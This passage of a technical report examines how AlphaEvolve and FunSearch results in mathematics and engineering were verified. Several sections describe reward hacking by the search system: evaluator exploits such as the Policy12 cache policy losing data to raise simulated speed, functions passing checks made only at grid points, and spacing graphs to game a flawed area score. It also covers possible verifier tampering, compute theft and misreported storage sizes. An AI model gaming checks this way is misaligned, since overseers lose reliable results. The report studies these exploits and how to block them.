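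(PAQ⁻¹)(QBR⁻¹) = P(AB)R⁻¹

which holds for any invertible matrices P, Q and R of the right sizes, and which turns any algorithm for AB into another with the same number of multiplications. In this case, P, Q and R have only 1 and the imaginary unit i on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The rational algorithm was thus only a change of coordinates away from the one that AlphaEvolve had found.

Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026), in *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices*, gave a version that works in any number system that allows division by 2 and accumulates less rounding error than earlier algorithms of this kind. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) then reduced the remaining operations to 204 additions, subtractions and scalings. It does not claim that this number is optimal or that the algorithm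 runs faster on a real machine.

The caution is sensible because, for matrices of ordinary numbers, the new algorithm takes more than twice as much work. The textbook method for 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications and 48 additions, or 112 operations, while the new one takes 252. It saves work only when the entries are themselves blocks, because multiplying two m×m blocks takes about 2m³ operations and adding them takes only m². If the textbook method handles the blocks, the new algorithm needs fewer operations in total from m = 6 upwards. AlphaEvolve's evaluator scored the number of multiplications because that number governs the total work for very large matrices, and the 4,096 equations have no bearing on anything else.

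### Other discoveries and how people checked them

Romera-Paredes and colleagues simplified by hand the program that produced FunSearch's 512-point cap set, turning it into an explicit construction. They found that this construction resembles the Hill cap, the largest possible cap set in dimension 6, which has 112 points.

Mathematicians are also interested in how fast the largest cap sets grow with the dimension. If cₙ is the largest size in dimension n, the capacity C is the least upper bound of cₙ^(1/n) over all n. Any cap set gives a lower bound on C. The new cap set gives 512^(1/8), or about 2.181, which is weaker than the existing bound of 2.2180.

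To do better, Romera-Paredes and colleagues turned to admissible sets, which specify how to combine small cap sets into large ones. An admissible set consists of vectors of length n with entries 0, 1 and 2. Each vector has exactly w non-zero entries, and no two vectors may have them in exactly the same positions. For any three of the vectors, some position must hold 0, 1 and 2, or 0, 0 and 1, or 0, 0 and 2, in any order. These conditions are finite and can be checked exactly, and an existing theorem converts the size of the set into a lower bound on C. A complete set with n = 12 and w = 7 raised the bound to 2.2184. One with n = 15 and w = 10 raised it to about 2.2195, and an incomplete set of 237,984 vectors with n = 24 and w = 17 raised it to 2.2202. They call this the largest improvement in 20 years. The best upper bound is 2.756, so most of the gap remains.

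AlphaEvolve raised the best known lower bound on the kissing number in 11 dimensions, the number of equal spheres that can fit around a central one, from 592 to 593. This result needed an extra step because the positions of spheres are not naturally whole numbers. Georgiev and colleagues gave the search a smooth score that added up the shortfall for every pair of spheres, each of radius 1, whose centres were less than 2 apart. A total of zero would mean that no spheres overlapped, but computers store such positions only approximately, so the total may never reach exactly zero. Once it was below about 10⁻²⁰, a mathematical argument could turn the approximate arrangement into an exact one.

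The final proof uses points with integer coordinates, none of them at the origin. If the smallest distance between any two points is at least the greatest distance of any point from the origin, then unit spheres placed around a central unit sphere in the directions of those points do not overlap. This holds because |x − y|² ≥ max(|x|², |y|²) implies 2x·y ≤ min(|x|², |y|²) ≤ |x||y|, so the angle between any two directions is at least 60 degrees, as the spheres require. In three dimensions, for example, there are 12 points with two coordinates equal to 1 or −1 and the third equal to 0. Each has squared length 2, and the closest pairs are also at squared distance 2, so 12 spheres fit. For 593 points, the verifier compares 175,528 squared distances, all of them whole numbers.

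Here the search loop optimized an approximate score, and the exact check came at the end. This is common because an exact yes or no gives a search little to improve on. When Georgiev and colleagues looked for cylinders that all touch one another, a score that varied smoothly with the distances worked better than one that counted touching pairs. Some approximate scores were exploited during runs, but a false object that scores well this way fails the exact check afterwards.

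Some problems can be checked directly. A difference basis for n is a set of integers in which every number from 1 to n is the difference of two members. For example, {0, 1, 4, 6} is a difference basis for n = 6. Mathematicians want the square of the set's size, divided by n, to be small. This four-element set gives 16/6, or about 2.667, and the best previously published set, with 128 elements, gave 2.6571. AlphaEvolve lowered the ratio to 2.6390, but only after Georgiev and colleagues gave it working code for a classical family called Singer difference sets.

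AlphaEvolve's new bounds on Ramsey numbers, from 2026, can also be verified by a finite check. The Ramsey number R(s, t) is the smallest n for which every graph on n points contains either s points all linked to one another or t points with no links between them. A single graph that contains neither proves that R(s, t) is greater than the graph's number of points. For example, a ring of five points, each linked to its two neighbours, has no three points all linked and no three all unlinked, so R(3, 3) is at least 6. Checking this means inspecting only ten triples. The number of groups to rule out grows quickly with the size of the graph, so an exact check can require a lot of computation.

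For problems about functions, the user can often choose a form for the function that makes an exact check possible. In the autocorrelation problem mentioned earlier, the score is the peak of the overlap f∗f divided by the squared total of the non-negative function f, and lower is better. If f is a step function with equal steps, f∗f consists of straight pieces, so its peak lies at one of finitely many corners. A constant function scores 2. The best bound before AlphaEvolve was 1.5099, and AlphaEvolve lowered it to 1.5053 and later to 1.5032.

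On a related problem, where higher is better, AlphaEvolve first improved the record from 0.8892 to 0.8962. Boyer and Li independently reached 0.9016 with gradient-based methods. After seeing this result, Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve for longer. It also found gradient-based methods and reached 0.961 with a function of 50,000 steps. They expect more steps would improve the result further.

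AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known result for 23 of the 67 problems that Georgiev and colleagues tried, and equalled it for 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians involved, told Quanta that an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months. The team needed a day or two for each, often in fields where none of them was an expert.

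### From a construction to a Lean proof

A verifier can check a single object exactly, but many theorems concern infinitely many objects. Georgiev and colleagues faced this difficulty with Kakeya sets over finite fields. In three dimensions, the space consists of p³ points whose coordinates are whole numbers modulo a prime p. A Kakeya set is a set of these points that contains a complete line in every direction, and the aim is to make it small.

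For p = 5 there are 125 points and 31 directions, so a computer can easily check whether a given set contains all the lines it needs. The researchers used the generalizer mode and scored each program on many large primes. AlphaEvolve found a construction with

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points for every prime that leaves remainder 1 on division by 4. This gives 53 points for p = 5, and building the set from the published formula and counting its points also gives 53. The previous bound had the same first two terms, with an unspecified remainder of order p.

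A program could be right for every prime in the evaluator's list and wrong for another, so these tests cannot prove a formula for all primes. Georgiev and colleagues therefore gave the construction to Deep Think, a Google reasoning system that writes proofs in ordinary mathematical language, and asked for an exact formula for the size. They compared the formula with the sizes they had computed for several primes. Agreement gave them "some confidence" in the proof, but a language model can reach a correct formula through a faulty argument.

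To be certain the proof was correct, the researchers used AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind system, to translate it into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every logical step. Lean checks proofs exactly, just as the 4,096 equations check multiplication algorithms. Readers therefore don't have to trust Deep Think or AlphaProof, though someone still has to confirm that the theorem's statement matches what was intended.

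The complete pipeline worked only in three dimensions, where the proofs were long but fairly elementary and Lean's library already contained what they needed. In four dimensions, Deep Think's proof involved elliptic curves, a much deeper subject, and AlphaProof could not handle it. There was also no exact formula for the size, so the researchers could not compare the proof with their computed numbers. They checked it by hand, and did the same in five dimensions. The four-dimensional construction was also less novel than it had looked because, apart from one three-dimensional slice, it matched a published construction up to a simple change of variables. Nobody had explicitly given AlphaEvolve that paper.

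People did more of the work on the closely related Nikodym sets. AlphaEvolve produced complicated surfaces that were hard for Deep Think to analyse. The researchers replaced them with simpler surfaces and a probabilistic argument, which gave a better bound than either AlphaEvolve's construction or the earlier literature.

### What the systems did not find

Georgiev and colleagues set out to report every problem they tried, even briefly, which helps readers judge the strength of the search. Terence Tao, one of the four co-authors, told Quanta Magazine that AI models in general are achieving "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures".

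AlphaEvolve sometimes fell short, including on problems with known answers. The Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality, which compares a function with its largest local averages, has a best constant of about 1.5675. AlphaEvolve's search mode reached 1.5080. Its generalizer mode stopped at 1.5, and hints from a relevant paper took it to about 1.533. In the ovals problem, which concerns closed curves, AlphaEvolve quickly found the circle but never the family of ovals that does equally well. For the Kakeya needle problem, which asks how little area a set of overlapping thin triangles can cover, it beat a classical construction at particular sizes, but its first general methods did worse than that construction when there were many triangles.

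According to Georgiev and colleagues, AlphaEvolve does well when it can gradually improve a smooth score and sometimes struggles otherwise. Romera-Paredes and colleagues similarly report that FunSearch needs a score that registers partial progress. This puts theorem-proving outside its scope, since it is unclear how to grade an incomplete proof.

Neither system can easily show that a construction is the best possible. In 11 dimensions, 593 spheres fit around a central one, and the best upper bound is 868. Lowering that bound requires an argument about every possible arrangement, and Georgiev and colleagues had no framework for using AlphaEvolve to find strong bounds of that kind.

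### What an exact check leaves open

A correct result can still be weak or already known. One problem in the original AlphaEvolve paper concerns an uncertainty principle, which limits how soon a function and its Fourier transform can both stop being negative. Novikov and colleagues reported lowering the upper bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. In the follow-up paper, Georgiev and colleagues cite a bound of 0.3283 from other researchers' work and an announced bound of 0.3102. AlphaEvolve's function was valid but seems not to have set a record. A verifier has no access to the literature, so any claim that a result is new depends on people's knowledge of earlier work.

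An exact evaluator also can't show whether the system discovered an answer or recalled it. When Georgiev and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on the Hausdorff–Young inequality, a classical result, it proposed the right function almost at once, apparently because the language model recognised the problem. A result that beats the best known one is better evidence of discovery, since nobody had written the answer down for the model to learn.

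The user may also have asked for something other than what turns out to matter. Quanta Magazine describes a case where this ended well. Five mathematicians wanted pairs of card orderings with a large d-invariant, a measure of how complicated the set of orderings between them is. AlphaEvolve ran overnight and produced about 50 lines of code. The researchers noticed that for decks whose size is a power of two, the program shrank to about five lines and the sets it found were hypercubes, the higher-dimensional versions of a cube. No part of the score referred to hypercubes. In other runs, however, Georgiev and colleagues found that the search sometimes drifted towards trivial solutions that satisfied the verifier, and they had to design the verifier to avoid this.

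The guarantee also depends on the user's verifier running unchanged. If a candidate program could alter that code during a run, a false object could get a high score. Novikov and colleagues published their constructions with code to check them, so anyone can repeat the check on a machine that no candidate program has touched. A faked result would fail that check, so any gain from it would be temporary. The absence of false theorems therefore belongs in the top row of the earlier table and is very weak evidence of restraint.

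An exact verifier removes the reason to fake a result, but a program can still gain by taking extra computing power. In search mode, a candidate program that got hold of a second computer could test twice as many objects in its allotted time, and any better object it found would pass the check because it would really be better. The verifier would not reveal the theft either, because a valid arrangement of 593 spheres is still valid if the program used somebody else's computer to find it.

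## Evaluators that measure speed and cost

AlphaEvolve's engineering results depend on an empirical evaluator, which runs each candidate program on a sample of inputs, in a simulator or on real hardware, and measures how well it does. Checking 4,096 equations is enough to determine whether a matrix multiplication algorithm is correct, but engineering results can't be verified this way. For example, nobody knows which jobs a data centre will receive next year, so no finite check can prove that one scheduling rule will waste less capacity than another.

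A measurement of speed or cost can be accurate for the sample tested but not hold beyond it. A candidate program can raise its score by fitting the chosen inputs, a simplification in the simulator or a flaw in the timing method, without being any better for the people who will use it. Engineers can sometimes guarantee that an evolved program still gives correct results, but they can only estimate how fast it will run in future use.

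### Scheduling jobs in Google's data centres

Borg, the system that manages Google's data centres, assigns each incoming job to a machine. If a machine runs out of memory while many of its processors are idle, those processors are stranded, because no new job can use them. AlphaEvolve evolved the function that scores machines for a job, starting from the one already in production. Novikov and colleagues published the result, which fits on one line. If the job needs a share c of a machine's free processors and a share m of its free memory, then

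score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and Borg favours the machine with the highest score.

Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 GB of memory. Machine A has 4 processors and 16 GB free, so c and m are both 0.5 and it scores −3. Machine B has 20 processors and 10 GB free, so c is 0.1, m is 0.8 and it scores about −9. Borg picks A, which still has 2 processors and 8 GB free for the next job. If the job had gone to B, B would have had 18 processors free but only 2 GB of memory.

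The evaluator was a simulator that used historical snapshots of the workloads and capacity of Google's machines. Novikov and colleagues then tested the function on recent workloads that the search had not seen, and rolled it out to every data centre. Measurements there agreed with the simulator. The function recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity, which would otherwise be stranded. According to their announcement, it had been in production for over a year by May 2025.

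The function only ranks machines that Borg has already found suitable, so it cannot send a job to a machine that is unable to run it. A bad function could waste capacity but do little else. The white paper does not name a reviewer, but it gives readability and ease of debugging as reasons for preferring AlphaEvolve to deep reinforcement learning, which would have produced a neural network instead of a formula.

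### Kernels and a circuit

A kernel is a small program that does one heavy calculation on a chip. To multiply large matrices, a kernel cuts them into tiles that fit into the chip's fast memory, and the best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices. AlphaEvolve evolved the rule that chooses the tile size for a kernel used in training Gemini. The evaluator timed the kernel on real TPUs, Google's AI chips. The rule changes only how the kernel divides the work, not the arithmetic, so the kernel stays correct under any rule.

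Novikov and colleagues collected matrix shapes from the kernel's users. They used half of the shapes in the search and kept the other half to test the finished rule. The rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the rule that experts had written, and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. They don't give separate speeds for the two halves, so it is unclear how much of the gain carried over to new shapes. Google put the rule into production, but the white paper does not describe a code review.

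The gap between 23% and 1% is ordinary arithmetic. If a kernel takes up a share p of the total time and becomes s times as fast, the share of the total time saved is

p × (1 − 1/s)

With s = 1.23 and a saving of 1%, p is about 5%. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) found the same limit when it profiled seven other workloads. The parts that kernels written by language models could plausibly speed up took between 8.9% and 58.2% of the running time.

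AlphaEvolve also worked on FlashAttention, a standard kernel for the step in which a language model relates the parts of its input to one another. For one model running on GPUs, it edited code that a compiler had already generated and optimised. This is riskier than choosing tile sizes because an edit can change the result. The evaluator measured running time and compared each version's outputs with those of the original on random inputs. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs, which random tests could not establish. The kernel became 32% faster, and the code that prepares its inputs and handles its outputs became 15% faster. Novikov and colleagues do not report deploying the new code, but say that such improvements could be built into compilers.

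AlphaEvolve rewrote the Verilog (a language for describing circuits) for part of a TPU's matrix multiplication unit to reduce area and power. It removed some unnecessary bits. TPU designers checked that the circuit still worked correctly, and Google included the change in an upcoming chip. The white paper gives no figure for the area or power saved. It also says that the software that later turns Verilog into a physical layout had independently found the same improvement, so the finished chip may have gained little from AlphaEvolve's change.

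### A kernel that is fast only on the tested sizes

An invented example shows what testing on new shapes can reveal. Suppose a chip processes a matrix of n rows in tiles of t rows, fills up the last tile with zeros, and spends t + 64 microseconds on each tile. The total time is then

⌈n/t⌉ × (t + 64)

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The existing kernel uses tiles of 128 rows. The evaluator times candidate programs on matrices with 768, 1,536 and 2,304 rows. One candidate always uses tiles of 768 rows, while another works out which of the two tile sizes is quicker for the matrix at hand.

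| Rows in the matrix | Always 128 | Always 768 | Quicker of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 (used in the search) | 1,152 | 832 | 832 |
| 1,536 (used in the search) | 2,304 | 1,664 | 1,664 |
| 2,304 (used in the search) | 3,456 | 2,496 | 2,496 |
| 200 (held out) | 384 | 832 | 384 |
| 800 (held out) | 1,344 | 1,664 | 1,344 |
| 1,500 (held out) | 2,304 | 1,664 | 1,664 |

On the three sizes used in the search, both candidates are 38% faster than the existing kernel, so the evaluator scores them equally. On the held-out sizes, the candidate with fixed tiles takes 3% longer than the existing kernel in total, while the flexible one is 19% faster. The fixed candidate gives correct results at every size, but it matches the flexible one's speed in the search only because all three sizes there happen to be multiples of 768.

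Whether this counts as a fault depends on which matrices the kernel will be used on. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) defends specialisation by shape, because fast GPU code relies on knowing the dimensions in advance. Its example of a specialised kernel runs 2.2 times as fast as the version in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. Testing that kernel on other shapes would measure its flexibility rather than its speed. The paper objects to shortcuts that depend on the test values. If a function should replace negative numbers with zero and every test value is positive, a kernel can pass by returning its input unchanged, even though it would give wrong results for negative numbers. For the Gemini kernel, taking shapes from real users was therefore a better test than inventing unusual ones.

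Held-out inputs reveal a failure only if it depends on something that differs between them and the training inputs. FunSearch's rules were tested on held-out inputs in bin packing, the problem of fitting items into as few bins as possible as they arrive, which is also the mathematical core of Borg's scheduling. *Beyond the Hype* (2025) reports that FunSearch evolved a rule on five training cases, and that the rule beat the best hand-designed ones on new cases with different numbers of items. However, the item sizes in the new cases came from the same distribution as those in the training cases. According to *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (2025), broader benchmarking has found that many rules evolved with language models do poorly outside narrow groups of cases.

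Random variation in the timings can also mislead a search. If 1,000 programs are equally fast and each timing has a random error with a standard deviation of 1%, the best timing will typically look about 3% faster than the average, and the search loop will select that program by chance. Timing the selected program again removes this bias, but it does not help when the check on the output is weak. Agarwal and colleagues found that one kernel in their own results, with a recorded speed-up of 283 times, had written only 0.3% of its output.

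### Cache policies and a gap in the simulator

A cache is a small, fast memory that holds copies of data a processor may soon need. When it is full, a replacement policy decides which block of data to remove. Gupta, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *ArchAgent*, used AlphaEvolve to evolve such policies as C++ code inside ChampSim, a widely used processor simulator. The score was the number of instructions the simulated processor completed per clock cycle.

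On SPEC 2006, a much-studied set of programs, the best evolved policy was 0.9% faster than the previous best, Mockingjay. On recorded workloads from Google's data centres, another evolved policy was 5.3% faster than the best earlier one. Because the simulator is slow, the search used short runs. The researchers then tested the results on longer runs, and some early gains did not carry over. The longer runs used the same workloads, so they were a weaker test than new workloads would have been.

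One of the early policies, Policy12, appeared to beat Mockingjay by 3% in one configuration and 4% in another. ChampSim does not support write-bypassing in the last level of cache, a technique in which new data skips the cache and goes straight to main memory. Only a debugging check enforced this rule, and the compiler leaves that check out of the fast version of the simulator, which Gupta and colleagues needed. Policy12 bypassed the cache anyway, and the simulator lost the data. This freed space in the cache and meant that the simulated memory never had to store the data. Losing data on a real machine would soon produce wrong answers, but ChampSim only replays a recorded list of memory accesses and never computes an answer, so it could not detect the error without the check.

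Gupta and colleagues call this a "simulator escape", but by the definitions used earlier it is an evaluator exploit, not a containment breach, because Policy12 used no system outside the run. The false gain was more than four times the genuine gains of 0.7% and 0.9% over Mockingjay that they later reported in the same two configurations. A search loop that selects by score would therefore have chosen the exploit over the real discovery.

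A policy could use at most 48 KB of extra memory, but ChampSim cannot measure how much a policy uses, so Gupta and colleagues stated the limit in the prompt. The mutation models sometimes ignored such instructions, and people had to check by hand that the final designs were realistic.

*ArchAgent v2* (Gonzalez, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) partly automated the storage check for prefetchers, which guess what data a processor will need and fetch it early. Each candidate program included a function that reported its storage size, and the evaluator rejected any candidate whose reported size was over the limit. The mutation model also wrote this function, and its prompt included an instruction to report the size truthfully. A candidate that understated its size could have exceeded the limit and scored better as a result. The researchers used language models to judge the reported sizes and checked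 the final design by hand.

This project tested performance better than the earlier one, because it used a public championship's training workloads for the search and the championship's held-out set for the final test. The evolved design was 3.8% faster than the championship's baseline and 0.3% faster than the winning human entry. It did best on single processors with slow memory, the configuration that one stage of the search weighted double. Its gains were limited on multi-core processors, where the search measured performance only in its last stage.

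### Compilers, databases, encryption and power grids

Compilers offer a cleaner measurement, at least when the aim is small programs, because a program's size is the same every time it is measured. *Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026) evolved the rule that the LLVM compiler uses to decide whether to replace a function call with a copy of the function's code. The compiler checks that a replacement is legal before it applies the rule, so any rule that fits into the compiler yields correct programs. The evaluator measured the size of one internal search application. The best rule found without separate tuning of its numerical settings made the application 5.23% smaller than LLVM's own rule did. An evolved rule also shrank four later monthly versions of the application by 5.75% to 5.95%, and more than ten other production programs by an average of 8.79%.

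Speed was harder to improve. Slides from LLVM (2025) describe an evolved rule that started 33% slower than the manual one and finished 0.2% slower. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, two searches from scratch failed to beat LLVM's rule, one of them after 100 rounds and about a week of evaluation. A third search beat it by starting from the best rule an earlier search had found.

The size result is probably the source of a figure that now circulates more widely. In a May 2026 update, Novikov and colleagues wrote that AlphaEvolve had contributed to compiler strategies that reduce the storage footprint of software by nearly 9%. InfoQ (2026) listed the 9% straight after a result for Spanner, Google's database, which makes it look like a saving in database storage. The Spanner result concerns write amplification, the ratio of data written to disk to data that users asked to store. Spanner periodically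 merges its files and so writes the same data several times. AlphaEvolve evolved the rules for merging and reduced the ratio by 20%, so a database that used to write 10 GB for each new gigabyte would now write 8 GB. Less merging often slows reads or takes up more disk space, but the update does not report the effect on either. It also does not describe the evaluator, the correctness check or any review.

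The work on homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with data without decrypting it, is much better documented. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* describes an evaluator that timed evolved kernels on real chips. For one encryption scheme, it encrypted random inputs, ran the code, decrypted the results and checked them against the right answers. For another, it used a hidden set of encrypted inputs and expected outputs. It also checked that the settings kept the encryption secure. Within 24 hours, the search made a key operation in the first scheme 2.5 times as fast, and two operations in the second 1.31 and 1.18 times as fast. A programmer reviews the best program before merging it into the library.

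The early tests did not cover every value of a lookup table with three inputs, so the researchers changed the evaluator to check them all. An exact check is possible for that part of the program because three binary inputs have only eight combinations. The researchers also found that speeding up polynomial multiplication alone did not make the complete operation faster, so they began to score candidates on the total time.

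The largest single gain in that project came from code that works only for certain inputs. AlphaEvolve removed a conversion step, so the chip now stores whole numbers in a format with eight significant bits. That format holds every whole number from 0 to 256 exactly, but 257 would become 256. The change is safe because the encryption scheme guarantees values from 0 to 255. Without that guarantee, it would be the same kind of error as in the kernel that works only on positive numbers, and random tests with small values would miss it.

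All of these timings come from one type of chip, the TPU v5e, and a kernel that is fast on one chip may not be fast on another. *KernelBenchX* (2026) tested other generated kernels and found that the share of correct kernels that ran slower than PyTorch's ranged from 18% on one Nvidia GPU to 76% on another.

Electricity grid operators must set the output of power stations so that supply meets demand at low cost without overloading any line. Google had trained a neural network to propose such settings, but only 14% of its proposals were feasible. The May 2026 update reports that AlphaEvolve helped raise this to over 88%, though a feasible setting can still be expensive. The update does not specify which code evolved or who reviewed it. Google describes the benefit for power grids as potential, based on simulations, so this is not a deployment like the one in Borg.

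### Who has checked the figures

Google or its research partners produced all of the AlphaEvolve figures above, and there seems to be no published outside audit of them. Outsiders could check some of the figures more easily than others.

| Use | Reported gain | Where measured | What outsiders can examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre scheduling | 0.7% of capacity | Google's data centres | the function, but not the workloads |
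| Gemini kernel | 23%; 1% of training time | Google's TPUs | a description |
| FlashAttention | 32% and 15% | GPUs | a description |
| TPU circuit | no figure | not stated | a description |
| Spanner | 20% less write amplification | not stated | a short announcement |
| Cache replacement | 0.9% and 5.3% | ChampSim | the simulator and the workloads |
| Power grids | 14% to over 88% feasible | simulations | a short announcement |
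| Homomorphic encryption | up to 2.5 times as fast | TPU v5e | code changes in a public library |

Some of the papers have co-authors from Berkeley, Cornell and Georgia Tech, but they worked on the projects, so they are not independent checkers. Google's own accounts can also differ on small details. The engineering time saved on the Gemini kernel is several months in the white paper but weeks in the announcement from the same week.

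Commercial users also report improvements. *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems* (Beyer, 2026) announced in July that any Google Cloud customer could use the system. The logistics company FM Logistic reports routes 10.4% more efficient than its previous, heavily optimised ones, and the payments company Klarna reports training one of its largest models twice as fast. InfoQ reports that code completion at the software company JetBrains responds 15% to 20% faster. These claims are somewhat more credible than a simulation alone, because the companies have a reason to notice if a promised saving never appears. But the claims reached the public mainly through Google's publicity, which is unlikely to include customers whose runs failed.

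### What a successful deployment tests

Deployment is a good test of a program's claimed benefit. Policy12 exploited ChampSim, where a missing check made lost data look like progress. If the scheduling function had merely exploited Google's simulator in a similar way, the data centres would not have recovered the predicted capacity. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* also advises users to measure their objective directly where they can.

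The savings from a deployed program give no information about the proposals that the system discarded, and neither does an engineer's review of that program before deployment. When the language model in Magellan wrote complete rules without a separate tool to adjust their settings, more than 65% of its proposals were invalid. Some may have failed to compile, and others could have attempted something that the evaluator did not allow.

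Good behaviour after deployment is also weak evidence that the search kept to its constraints, because Borg's scoring function only turns four numbers into one and has almost no opportunity to break rules. The search had more freedom, and evidence about it has to come from the candidate programs. Gonzalez and colleagues reviewed more than 12,000 evolved prefetchers, but they were studying how good designs develop, not looking for attempts to get round the rules.

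## Evaluator exploits reported in AlphaEvolve runs

Policy12, the cache policy that gained speed by losing data, is one of many evaluator exploits that AlphaEvolve has produced. In their mathematical experiments, Georgiev and colleagues observed a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system found loopholes in the set-up of a problem instead of real solutions. They say this typically happened when an evaluator checked a condition at only a limited number of points, although it had to hold everywhere, or when it relied on answers from cheap language models, which were often wrong.

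In a blog post reproduced in *math discovery at scale*, Terence Tao, one of the paper's four authors, also wrote that AlphaEvolve was "extremely good" at finding exploits in the verification code, which he thought was perhaps unsurprising. Some exploits used degenerate solutions, and others took advantage of code that was too forgiving of approximate answers.

### A condition checked at eleven points

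An invented example shows how a leaky check fails. Suppose the task is to find a function f on the interval from 0 to 1 with the smallest possible integral, subject to f(x) ≥ 0 everywhere. The correct minimum is 0. The evaluator computes the integral exactly, but checks the condition only at x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. A candidate program can then submit

f(x) = −A sin²(10πx)

At each of the eleven points, 10πx is a multiple of π, so the sine is zero and the function passes. Everywhere else it is negative. Since sin² averages 1/2 over whole periods, the integral is −A/2. Increasing A always lowers the integral, so there is no best value at which the search would stop.

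A finer grid does not help, because −A sin²(1000πx) passes a check at 1,001 evenly spaced points and has the same integral. Random points would catch both functions, but they would often miss a narrow dip. Suppose f is 0 except on an interval of width 0.001, where it equals −D. A hundred random points all miss the dip about 90% of the time, and the integral is −D/1000, which again has no lower limit as D grows.

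One fix is to restrict what a program can submit. The program returns ten numbers, and the evaluator builds a function that takes each number as its constant value on one tenth of the interval. The evaluator can then check whether f ≥ 0 at every point with ten comparisons. The integral is the mean of the ten numbers, so no valid function scores below 0. A step function can only approximate a smooth one, but more steps improve the approximation.

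Another fix is to limit how steep f may be. If f changes by at most L per unit of x, between two grid points it can fall at most 0.05L below its value at the nearer one. Requiring f ≥ 0.05L at the grid points therefore guarantees f ≥ 0 everywhere, but it also rejects some valid functions, including the best one, f = 0.

### Exploits in the mathematical problems

The evaluator for the first problem that Georgiev and colleagues tried had a similar flaw, except that it used sampling to estimate the score itself. The goal was to find a function whose smallest overlap with copies of itself, shifted by up to one unit, is as large as possible relative to the square of the function's total. The best known example gives 0.37, and a theorem rules out anything above 0.411. AlphaEvolve could suggest any function, and the evaluator estimated the integrals numerically. Every run eventually produced a highly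 irregular function for which the estimates were badly wrong and the scores impossibly high.

The researchers put this down to inexperience. They did not repair the experiment, but they say they would now use search mode and allow only bounded step functions with fixed-width steps. That set-up improved all the previous bounds on the related problems they tried.

The evaluator for a problem about graphs had a less obvious flaw. A graph with a given share of all possible links must contain at least a certain share of all possible triangles (three nodes all linked to one another). The task was to find this minimum for every share of links. AlphaEvolve returned 100 graphs in a compact numerical form, and the evaluator plotted each one as a point, with its share of links on one axis and its share of triangles on the other. It then joined neighbouring points with straight lines and gave better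 scores for a smaller area underneath. The area soon fell below that under the true curve, which mathematicians already knew exactly.

The error came from the straight lines between graphs. A large graph with two equal groups of points and every possible link between the groups has half of all possible links and no triangles. With three equal groups, it has 2/3 of all possible links and 2/9 of all possible triangles. Halfway along the line between these two graphs, the share of links is 7/12 and the share of triangles is 1/9, or about 0.111. But the exact formula gives a minimum of about 0.119 at that point, so the evaluator credited graphs that cannot exist. AlphaEvolve spaced its graphs so that the lines cut off as much of the curve as possible.

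The repaired evaluator used only what each graph implies about graphs with more or fewer links. Removing links never adds triangles, and adding links raises the share of triangles by at most three times the rise in the share of links. The evaluator therefore drew a horizontal line to the left of each point and a line of slope 3 to the right, and scored the area below all of these lines. At 7/12, the lowest value that the two graphs above can justify is now 0.222, and lowering it requires another graph near that point. With this change, AlphaEvolve converged to the correct curve.

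Tao's example of forgiving code comes from Paul Erdős's question of whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. In a counterexample, every vertex would have four others at the same distance. The first verifier accepted distances that were only approximately equal, which rewarded placing vertices close together. Suppose four vertices lie nearly in a straight row, spaced s apart, and a fifth lies directly opposite the middle of the row at a distance of 1. Its distances to the four vertices then differ by only about s². With s = 0.001, they agree to about one part in a million.

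In the version Georgiev and colleagues describe, the evaluator first scales the polygon to a standard size and then divides the error by the square of its shortest side. In the example, s² divided by s² is 1 however small s becomes, so moving the vertices closer together does not improve the score. AlphaEvolve then found polygons in which every vertex has three others at the same distance from it, but it found none in which every vertex has four.

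For other problems, the paper describes precautions without saying whether an exploit had prompted them.

| Problem | Weak point | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Cylinders that all touch one another | rounding errors when cylinders are almost parallel | they must touch inside a cube 100 units wide |
| Points that form no large convex polygon | points that almost coincide or lie almost in line | reject any set with very close points or very thin triangles |
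| Packing shapes into a larger copy | slight overlaps that save space | a penalty large enough that overlap never pays |
| Points and lines that meet as often as possible | points that lie almost on a line | allow only whole-number points and lines with rational slopes and intercepts |
| Largest solid that fits through a corridor with two turns | parts that leave the corridor between recorded positions | count only the parts that provably stay inside throughout |

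These precautions have drawbacks. Restricting points to a whole-number grid rules out some arrangements of points and lines. For the uncertainty principle, the researchers had a fast verifier that used ordinary computer arithmetic and could be exploited, and a slower, more reliable one that used exact fractions. For the corridor, strict counting shows that AlphaEvolve's solid has a volume of at least 1.81, slightly below the estimate of 1.84. That loss seems well worth accepting, since 1.81 still exceeds the estimated volumes of the two best earlier candidates, 1.74 and 1.77.

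A surprising score can also expose a mistake in the mathematics. In a problem about polynomials, the researchers believed they knew exactly which pairs of constants make a certain inequality true, and they asked AlphaEvolve to find counterexamples for all the others. It found none for some of those pairs. The researchers had forgotten that the polynomial's roots must sum to zero, which excludes the extreme cases they had in mind. AlphaEvolve's results suggested two new inequalities, which another mathematician later proved.

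### Evolved programs that question language models

In two side experiments, Georgiev and colleagues let the evolved code query other language models. Each evaluation needed dozens or hundreds of calls, so the researchers could afford only very cheap models.

The first experiment was a game of guessing a hidden function. A program earned 1,000 units for each correct guess. It lost 1 unit each time it looked up the function's value at a point and 10 each time it questioned an "oracle", a language model with access to the function. It also lost 10 units each time it queried a model without access to the function, and it could run any code that model returned. The game ended after five wrong guesses, and the evaluator used about a hundred functions so that luck would not decide the score.

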